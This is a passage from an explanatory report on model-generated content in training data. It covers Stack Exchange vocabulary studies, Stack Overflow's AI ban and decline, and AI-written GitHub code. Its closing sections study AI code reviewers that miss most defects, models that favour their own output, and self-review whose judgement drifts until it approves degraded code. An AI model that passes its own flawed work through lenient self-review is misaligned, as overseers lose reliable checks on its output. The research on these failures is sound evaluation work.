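Use of the listed words rose 14 percent, but only 10 percent without "ensure". "Delve" did not rise at all, although it is on the list because models overuse it. Liu also tried using the data to select the words, but the procedure mostly picked words from topics that had grown, such as "children", "marriage" and "oxygen".

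Sites varied widely around this average. Liu ranked them by how often people had edited pre-ChatGPT answers within 30 days of posting. On the least edited third of sites, the listed words rose about 29 percent relative to the control words. They rose about 8 percent on the middle third and not at all on the most edited third. The largest increases came on small sites about particular products and technologies, such as the shopping software Magento and the cryptocurrency Monero. There was no change in the listed words on Skeptics and Role-playing Games, where more than half of answers received an early edit.

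### Why editing may not be the cause

Editors rewriting model text does not explain the difference between sites. If it did, the difference should be small among answers that nobody edited, but Liu found that it was larger there than in the full sample. Edits made long after posting cannot explain it either, because the number of listed words barely changed between two copies of the archive seven months apart.

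The pattern followed how often people edited their own answers, and edits by others explained little more once Liu accounted for that. This weakens the suggestion that people avoid posting model text where others are likely to correct it.

Three explanations remain. People who often revise their answers may prefer to write them themselves. The least edited sites are mostly small support forums, where model answers may have been more useful and more welcome. Or moderators of heavily edited sites may have deleted more model answers before September 2023, the date of the earlier copy. Liu found no sign of these extra deletions in the gaps that deleted posts leave in the numbering, but could not rule them out. Telling the explanations apart would take surveys or usage logs showing who used a model on each site.

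The association between editing and the rise is probably real, though its cause is unclear. It calls for some caution because Liu had planned to explain the rise by how much code a site's questions contain, and found the link with editing while comparing 15 site characteristics. But editing explained 17 to 18 percent of the variation between sites, and no other characteristic explained more than 4 percent. When Liu split the sites in half at random 500 times, editing was the strongest of the 15 in the first half 97 percent of the time.

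The vocabulary measure also does not test whether the answers were correct. A single figure for the whole network would mislead developers, since a training set drawn mostly from small technical forums probably contains a larger share of model text than the network average. The data also end in March 2024. Later models may favour different words, and researchers who reused the old word list could mistake that change for a fall in contamination.

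### Stack Overflow's ban

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), too few of the answers were correct, yet they looked good and took almost no effort to produce. People posted thousands of them, often without the expertise to check them, and overwhelmed the volunteers who review posts. The few moderators on duty that weekend called the ban temporary because they did not think they had the right to impose a permanent one.

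The ban is now permanent and broader. As of 29 July 2026, it forbids all use of generative AI in posts, including asking a model to reword the user's own answer. Only profile text is exempt. Moderators can sanction users even if their posts would otherwise be acceptable.

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones the accuracy argument describes. The site's help page also gives a reason that doesn't depend on accuracy. Anyone who wanted an AI answer could already have got one elsewhere, according to the page as recounted in DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*.

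Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated posts does not guarantee that its archive is free of them. *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, a post on a sister site, describes an instruction that moderators across the network could no longer act on a post merely because it looked AI-generated or a detection tool had flagged it. Liu dates the instruction to May 2023, and a moderators' strike followed from June to August. The ban also discourages labelling, because anyone who posts model output on Stack Overflow has a reason to hide it. Stack Exchange sites that allow model output require users to mark it as not their own work.

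*Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with a Reddit forum and finds that Stack Overflow answers received more upvotes after the ban. People also posted fewer questions and answers, and there seem to have been fewer first-time contributors. The answers may have been better, but readers may also have spread a similar number of votes over fewer of them.

### Who still asks and answers

Stack Overflow's public database, the Data Explorer, lets anyone count its questions by month. The counts for a given month change depending on when someone runs the query. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) used a reading from early August, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, used data up to 24 October:

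| Month | Early August reading | Late October reading |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| September 2026 | n/a | 969 |

Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), published in mid-August, gives a third figure for July, 1,304. The database leaves out deleted questions, which could explain why the July count kept falling, but not why the counts for December 2025 and June 2026 rose. The recent monthly figures are therefore rough, but all three July figures are more than 99 percent below the peak.

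The decline began before ChatGPT. By November 2022 the monthly count had fallen to 109,120, about half its peak. Many programmers blame strict moderation and an unfriendly tone towards beginners. That drop took more than eight years, but the count then fell below 18,000 in only about two more.

The evidence on who left is mixed. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* reports that high-reputation users left at an accelerating rate after generative AI became widely available, steadily closing a gap, which suggests that experts had been more likely than others to stay but were becoming less so. Ching's explanation is that AI makes it harder to tell an expert's answer from a novice's, so experts get less recognition for their effort. Amir (2026) also covers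 this explanation in *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'*.

In a study of seven Stack Exchange communities, Du, Li and colleagues at Beijing Normal University found that the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half on the sites where AI answers best, with little change among committed regulars, according to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026). An earlier analysis by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting on Stack Overflow fell at every level of experience, while user-rated quality did not drop significantly, according to INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing*.

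The studies cover different sites and periods and measure different things. If regulars stay but newcomers don't, a site loses its future experts before its current ones. Its judgement would weaken sooner if the current experts left first.

The remaining questions also seem to be harder. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) finds that people increasingly bring complex problems to the site. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that seven months after ChatGPT's release, novel questions made up 40.9 percent of posts, the highest share recorded between 2020 and 2023. New answers may therefore be more useful as training data, but fewer readers can judge them.

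### How fewer voters weaken correction

When a site has fewer active users, they correct fewer mistakes, even if nobody posts model output. Suppose one reader in 500 tries the `isdigit()` answer on a negative number, notices the failure and leaves a comment. With 5,000 readers a year, someone will almost certainly comment that year. With 500 readers the chance is 63 percent, and with 50 it is about 10 percent.

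Votes also become noisier when fewer people vote, which makes selection less accurate if voters tend to judge well and less harmful if they tend to judge badly. Suppose each voter independently has a 60 percent chance of preferring the correct one of two answers. The correct answer then wins 98 percent of the time with 101 voters, 75 percent with 11, and 65 percent with three. If each voter instead has a 60 percent chance of preferring the wrong answer, the correct one wins only 2 percent of the time with 101 voters but 35 percent with three.

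This noise matters for training because, under Askell and colleagues' scoring rule, a single upvote can turn two unaccepted answers into a training pair.

Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. Its head of community argued in a reply on 29 October 2026 that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge" (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). In the company's 2026 survey, 64 percent of respondents said they visit less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI-generated answers.

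According to PPC Land's yearly totals, people posted about 1.3 million questions from January 2023 to July 2026, roughly 5 percent of the 24 million on the site. Most of the archive therefore predates ChatGPT, and a model can still learn from it. But old answers need maintenance, and a programmer who gets one through an assistant can't see the comments below it or vote it down there. If the code fails, she complains in a private chat instead.

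Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, propose that AI companies send forums the questions their models cannot answer, and that the forums choose which ones to publish. In simulations with real Stack Exchange questions, the questions most useful to a model often differed from those that attracted the most views. A scheme in which neither side revealed its private information still achieved 51 to 63 percent of the model's estimated ideal benefit and 58 to 70 percent of the forum's. The simulations used a model's uncertainty about a question as a proxy for what it could learn, so they did not test whether experts would answer.

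### Small-language Wikipedias

Machine translations can make up much of a small-language Wikipedia edition when almost nobody is left to correct mistakes. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), by the journalist Jacob Judah, describes the Greenlandic edition, where people who did not speak the language had written most articles, many of them with machine translation. Its main administrator asked Wikipedia to close it, and a committee agreed. Volunteers who work in four African languages told Judah that 40 to 60 percent of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

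These errors can easily get back into translation systems, because Wikipedia is one of the largest collections of online text in some languages and developers use it as training data. An article produced by a poor system can stay up without any votes if no fluent reader corrects it, and developers may then train the next system on it. Stack Overflow is far from this point, but answers about a new programming library with few expert users could have a similar problem.

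### Model output on GitHub

Model-written code has no telltale word like "delve", so researchers use classifiers or look for the signatures that some AI tools leave. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise Python functions written by a model, then applied it to 80 million commits that 200,000 GitHub users made from 2018 to 2024. They estimate that by December 2024 models wrote about 30 percent of the Python functions contributed from the United States, compared with 24 percent in Germany, 22 percent in India and 12 percent in China. New GitHub users relied on AI more than experienced ones.

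Commits from 2018 can be used to measure how often a classifier raises false alarms, because AI coding assistants were not yet in general use and nearly everything it flags from that year was written by people. It is harder to measure how much model code the classifier misses, because nobody has a comparable set of commits known to contain model code that programmers edited. The estimate of model-written code also covers only one programming language and predates the coding agents that now make whole commits by themselves.

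Counting commits that carry a coding agent's name gives lower figures. In February 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the share of public GitHub commits written by Anthropic's agent Claude Code at 4 percent. Such a count misses suggestions accepted in an editor, code pasted from a chat and commits whose author removed the agent's name, and it treats a one-line change the same as a thousand-line one. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) looked for any trace of a coding agent in 129,134 projects and found one in an estimated 16 to 23 percent of them, counting a project whether an agent wrote one file or all of them.

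The three figures describe functions, commits and projects, so they do not conflict. All are probably too low for late 2026, because coding agents have improved and spread since researchers collected the data. None measures how much of a training corpus models wrote. If a corpus contains equal amounts of code from each of ten years, and models wrote 30 percent of the code from the last two, then models wrote 6 percent of the corpus. Among code that uses a library released last year, the share would be 30 percent.

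Relying on signatures to identify AI-written code also limits what researchers can learn about its quality. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues studied 302,600 AI-written commits, but they could include only commits that named a tool. People who remove the name may edit the code more carefully, or they may not want reviewers to know they used AI.

### Dating and filtering a corpus

The simplest way to keep generated text out of a corpus is to include only text from before a cutoff date. The widely used word-frequency database wordfreq has no data from after 2021. Robyn Speer stopped updating it in 2024 because generated text had polluted the web pages it drew on.

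How well a cutoff works depends on what the date records. Stack Exchange dates each answer, but its public archive holds only the latest version, so an answer from 2021 could contain text that someone added in 2024. This seems rare, since Liu found that only 1.7 percent of the 2021 and 2022 answers that people had edited by April 2024 received their first edit after November 2022. The date a crawler saved a web page is the latest its text could have been written, so a page saved in 2021 cannot contain later text, but one saved in 2025 may be of any age. Commit dates are less reliable because programmers can set them, so an old copy of the repository is better evidence.

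Excluding everything posted after ChatGPT's release would remove only a small part of Stack Overflow, but developers who want material on newer software have to filter the later posts. The classifier described earlier flags 80 percent of model text and 2 percent of human text. If model text makes up 5 percent of a corpus, deleting everything the classifier flags would lower that share to about 1 percent. If editing cuts the detection rate to 50 percent, the share would fall only to 2.6 percent. The deleted human text would come disproportionately from people who write like a model.

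Ordinary quality filters do not check whether a person or a model wrote a text. A filter trained partly on synthetic examples, like the *DataComp-LM* classifier, may even favour model output. The leading AI companies disclose little about how they date or filter public data.

Labelling model output when it appears would avoid much of this guesswork. In June 2026, Stack Overflow opened a trial version of a separate site, Stack Overflow for Agents, where coding agents post problems and solutions under their human owners' accounts (Stack Overflow, 2026). The site instructs agents to show their drafts to their owners before publishing. Agents and developers then report whether a solution worked and under what conditions. They earn reputation for these reports rather than for posting.

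The company offers the results to AI laboratories for fine-tuning and evaluation. A developer who trains on them at least knows that agents wrote the posts. Reports from people who ran the code could also be better evidence than a vote. But agents can file those reports too, so some of the approval of this model output will also come from models.

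## Whether a model can check the output it will be trained on

Agents can vouch for other agents' solutions on Stack Overflow's trial site, and AI tools already review one another's code on GitHub. If a project merges AI-reviewed code and a model developer later trains on it, the same kind of model may have written, approved and learned from that code. People approve faulty code too, but a model that reviews its own work may miss the mistakes it tends to make.

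### How much code AI tools review

According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot was doing more than one in five code reviews on GitHub by March 2026, and more than 12,000 organisations ran its reviews automatically on every pull request. In August, GitHub (2026) extended these automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent.

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 2.83 million public pull requests that carried a coding agent's signature. AI tools had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8 percent, and the same product was both author and reviewer in 208,145 of those. Copilot reviewed about 96 percent of its own pull requests that had any AI review. The same product does not always mean the same model, since one product can run several models and two products can share one. People may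 also have reviewed some of these pull requests.

Humans still review some of the code that agents write. Duma and colleagues found that, in popular repositories, 59 percent of the agents' pull requests with a recorded review had reviews only from agents. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that the share of repositories merging all their agents' pull requests without review fell from 34 percent in May 2025 to 13 percent in February 2026. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI review. Of those surveyed, 47 percent said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote, while 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. Anthropic's Claude Code team combines automated checks and AI review with human approval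 that depends on how risky a change is, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026).

User approval also shapes AI reviewers. GitHub judges Copilot's code reviews partly by the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on its comments, and partly by whether people fix the problems it points out before merging. Neither signal measures the bugs Copilot fails to mention, and Copilot makes no comments in 29 percent of its reviews. GitHub also tests Copilot on known faults, but its post does not give the share that Copilot finds.

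### What AI reviewers miss

The most recent evidence comes from *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026). Three Claude 5.5 models, each at three levels of effort, reviewed 90 changes that various coding agents had made to Django, a Python web framework. The models could run the code and write their own tests. All 90 changes passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of every label. The largest model at high effort did best but still accepted 45 percent of the wrong changes, while the smallest at low effort accepted 78 percent.

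Across all nine settings, the reviewers accepted 59 percent of wrong changes and 91 percent of correct ones. By Feng and colleagues' formula, a verifier this accurate raises the tolerable share of wrong examples from 50 to 61 percent. About 17 percent of the agents' Django changes that pass the original tests fail the stricter ones. Among the changes such a reviewer approved, that share would fall to about 11 percent. Training on the approved changes would therefore be somewhat better than training on all of them, but the reviewer would still accept most of the wrong changes that passed the original tests.

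The true miss rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the bug report may not have asked for the behaviour that the stricter test checks.

Older models also missed most bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known defect. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 percent, although 78 percent of its comments were rated useful. A reviewer can therefore get good ratings for its comments while missing most defects. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight models found 15 to 31 percent of the problems that human reviewers had raised.

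Pereira and colleagues also had each model criticise and revise its own review. This raised the detection rate for all four models, though the gain for GPT-5.2 was small enough to be due to chance. Checking its own work can therefore help a model, at least when the model isn't retrained on the result.

### Five rounds of training on self-selected code

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, did retrain models on the results. They used four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selection. They compared three kinds of selection:

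- No filter, so the model trained on whatever it wrote.
- A fixed external filter. One version kept programs that Python could compile, which mainly means that their syntax was valid. The other rejected very short or repetitive programs.
- The model's own score. One version kept the programs with the lowest perplexity, meaning those the model found least surprising. The other asked how much more likely the model was to label a program "good" than "bad", and kept the top quarter.

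The researchers tested the models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems with thorough tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the start and after five rounds, using the better of the two filters of each kind:

| Model and test | Start | No filter | External filter | Own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
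| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 15.9 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2, MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| Code Llama, MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 13.2 | 17.5 |

Every model got much worse with every filter. Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 1.5 billion parameters, fell furthest on HumanEval+. Its score dropped from 37.2 percent to 4.3 percent without a filter, to 9.8 percent with the compile check and to 12.2 percent with self-scoring.

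The filters did change what the models learned from. In the last round, 89.8 percent of the programs that passed Qwen2.5-Coder's compile check executed. When the model scored its own programs, 32.0 percent of those it accepted executed, which was no better than the 33.4 percent without a filter.

Song and colleagues conclude that training a model on its own output is stable only if something outside the model verifies that output. They argue that when a model reviews its own code, its judgment shifts as the code degrades, until it approves degraded code as readily as good code.

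### Why a reviewer with no preferences has no effect

Their main theorem describes the end point of that drift. Suppose that for some task the model writes program c in a share p(c) of its attempts, and the reviewer accepts c with probability r(c). The share of c among the accepted programs is then

q(c) = p(c) × r(c) / (sum of p × r over all programs)

Now let the reviewer accept every program that the model is likely to write with the same probability κ. Each term in the sum is a program's share times κ. The shares add up to 1, so the whole sum equals κ, and

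q(c) = p(c) × κ / κ = p(c)

The accepted programs have the same mix as the unreviewed ones, so a model trained on them learns what it would have learned without a reviewer. If 70 of 100 programs use `isdigit()`, 30 use the correct conversion code, and the reviewer accepts 90 percent of each, the accepted set contains 63 and 27, the same 70 to 30 ratio. A stricter reviewer with no preference between the two kinds would only mean the model has to write more programs to get the same number accepted.

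The proof is correct, but it assumes the equal scores and does not show that a self-reviewing model ends up giving them. The result also applies to any other reviewer that scores the answers equally. Both answers in the example compile, so an external compile check would also leave them at 70 to 30. But a self-reviewing model that accepted 90 percent of its correct answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.5.

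The filters in the experiment did not reach the theorem's end point either. The "good or bad" filter always kept the top-scoring quarter of programs, so raising every score by the same amount would not change which ones it kept. With SantaCoder, the share of programs that passed the perplexity filter rose from 16.7 to 23.5 percent over the five rounds. This suggests the filter loosened somewhat, but it still rejected more than three quarters of the programs.

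Song and colleagues' second result limits how much the training set can change when an AI reviewer replaces an external one. Suppose the external reviewer accepts at least a share z of the model's output on every task, and the two reviewers' probabilities of accepting any given program differ by at most ε. Each program's share of the accepted output then differs between the two reviewers by at most 2ε/z, summed over all programs. With ε = 0.05 and z = 0.5, the limit is 0.2, which means at most a tenth of the training set would differ. The guarantee is weaker when the model writes mostly bad code. If the external reviewer would accept only a tenth of the output, the same ε could change up to half of the training set.

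### What the comparison supports

The results do not show that external filters work better than self-scoring. On HumanEval+, self-scoring preserved more of the original ability than the better external filter in three of the four models. On MBPP+, each method did better than the other in two models, but StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better with no filter than with either method.

Compiling is also a very weak test of correctness, and none of the filters tested whether a program did what the task asked. In a separate check of 500 programs per setting, Song and colleagues counted a program as passing even if it could not import a library, as long as it had no other fault. Of the programs from models trained with the compile check, 88 to 89 percent passed, but only 11 to 12 percent ran without error. If Song and colleagues calculated the 89.8 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder in the same way, most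 of those programs may never have run to the end.

The filters also differed in how much they rejected. To get 5,000 programs from Qwen2.5-Coder in the last round, the compile check needed 5,568 candidates and self-scoring needed 20,000. A filter that rejects three quarters of the candidates can improve or degrade the training data far more than one that rejects a tenth. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the type of filter with the effect of its strictness.

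Chance probably explains some of the differences. The researchers report 200 attempts at each problem, but their HumanEval+ scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems solved out of 164, as they would with one attempt at each. If there was only one attempt, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 20 problems after self-scoring and 16 after the compile check, a difference that chance could easily produce. Each result also comes from a single training run, which adds uncertainty.

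Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They reversed some of the compile check's decisions at random and measured how much of its starting score a model kept on HumanEval, the original version of the test. It kept 23 percent with no reversals, 4 percent when they reversed a twentieth of the decisions, and 26 percent when they reversed a fifth. It is hard to see why a filter that makes more mistakes would work better, so results probably vary a lot between runs.

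The main comparison also included no fresh human code, although fresh human data limited the damage in several experiments on model collapse. When Song and colleagues made 5 percent of the training set fresh, verified data from outside the loop, the model kept 18 percent of its starting score, compared with 25 percent without that data. Because results varied so much between runs, this is weak evidence that fresh data is useless, but it suggests that 5 percent is not a reliable fix.

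The experiment gives good evidence that small code models lose ability when developers repeatedly fine-tune them on their own output, and that neither syntax and length checks nor the models' own scores prevent this. Song and colleagues may still be right to recommend outside verification, but they did not test a strong form of it.

### Ten generations without a filter

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (*Chasing Shadows*, 2025) ran a longer loop with no selection. They fine-tuned the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 50,000 Python samples, had it write 50,000 synthetic samples, and trained the next model on those. They repeated this for ten generations, replacing the old data each time.

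The researchers measured the output's perplexity with the first fine-tuned model. Both the average and the spread rose over the generations, so later models wrote code to which the first model assigned lower and lower probability. This is good evidence of drift, but perplexity does not measure correctness, since an unusual program can be right and a familiar one, like the `isdigit()` check, can be wrong. The experiment also provides no evidence about review, because every output went into the next training set.

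Using perplexity as a self-check is a problem when the model that computes it is also being retrained. Evertz and colleagues kept the first model as a fixed reference, which let them see the drift. Song and colleagues' filter computed perplexity with the current model, so its standard changed as the model was retrained. The model could therefore assign low perplexity to its own degraded code.

### Models that prefer their own output

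Song and colleagues suggest that self-preference is one reason self-review fails. They cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that language models used as judges recognise and favour their own output.

A judge's general preference for its own outputs makes no difference in a loop where one model writes every candidate. If the judge adds a bonus b to the reward r of anything it recognises as its own, every candidate's e^r is multiplied by e^b, and that factor cancels when the shares are rescaled.

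A judge's preference for its own output matters when human and model outputs compete for places in a training set. If a judge is 1.5 times as likely to accept its own code as equally good human code, and half the code in the pool is human, only 40 percent of the selected code will be human. Repeated selection would shrink that share further, so self-preference could remove the human data that limits popular errors.

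A preference for familiar code can do harm even when one model writes all the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite research suggesting that judges may favour output that looks more familiar to them, and a perplexity filter selects for familiarity directly. In the `isdigit()` example, 70 percent of the answers contain the error. If those answers are less surprising to the model than the correct ones, a filter that keeps the least surprising quarter will keep only wrong answers, which is worse than accepting every answer.

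Public review data do not settle whether coding tools are lenient when reviewing their own work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other agents, while OpenAI Codex left about 0.9 on both. These averages don't suggest leniency, since one would expect a lenient tool to comment less on its own work. But the pull requests differed in size, language and project, and nobody checked whether the comments were right.

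### Real tests and separate reviewers

Loops that check whether an answer is correct have done better than the one Song and colleagues ran. For example, Zhang's mathematics model and Rad and colleagues' Python model both improved when a reasonably reliable program checked their answers. These studies used different models, tasks and training methods, so they do not show how Song and colleagues' models would have done with real tests. But they make it unlikely that training on model output always ends in decline.

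Tests lose some of this advantage if the model writes them itself. A model that mistakenly uses `isdigit()` to recognise every number will probably test it on "42" and "hello" but not on "-5", which `isdigit()` rejects. If the model also rewrites the tests after each round, they are no longer an independent check.

A separate reviewer model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the output. Suppose the writer misunderstands 10 coding tasks out of 100 and gets them wrong, and the reviewer also misunderstands 10 and approves wrong code only on those. The reviewer will approve about one of the 10 wrong programs if its misunderstandings are unrelated to the writer's, but all 10 if both models misunderstand the same tasks. Either reviewer might get the same score on a test of overall accuracy. Models from different companies may share many misunderstandings if they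 learned from the same public code.

Running code can also catch different faults than reading it does. Shen and colleagues cite research in which reviewers that ran the code and reviewers that only read it had complementary strengths and worked best together.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose putting known bugs into realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the pull request's author, a related model or an independent one. That would measure shared blind spots directly, but it would not show what happens after several rounds of training.

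To find that out, researchers could start several copies of one code model and give each copy a different reviewer. In every round, each copy would write the same number of programs, and each reviewer would keep the same share of them, so that strictness could not explain the results. The reviewers would be

- the current version of the model
- a frozen copy of the model from before the first round
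- an unrelated model that is about as accurate at the start
- a set of hidden tests that people wrote
- a random choice, as the baseline

The frozen copy is the most informative of these because it starts with the same blind spots as the current model but cannot drift. If the current model reviewed worse than its frozen copy, the drift that Song and colleagues describe would be the likely cause. If both did about equally badly and the unrelated model did better, shared blind spots would be the better explanation. If all three models did clearly worse than the hidden tests, model review itself would be too weak.

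The researchers would run each arrangement with and without fresh human code, repeat it several times to measure the effect of chance, and score the final models on problems that no reviewer had seen. They should also use a second set of hidden tests to record how often each reviewer accepts correct and wrong programs in every round. They could then see whether a reviewer was getting worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones before the final scores fell.
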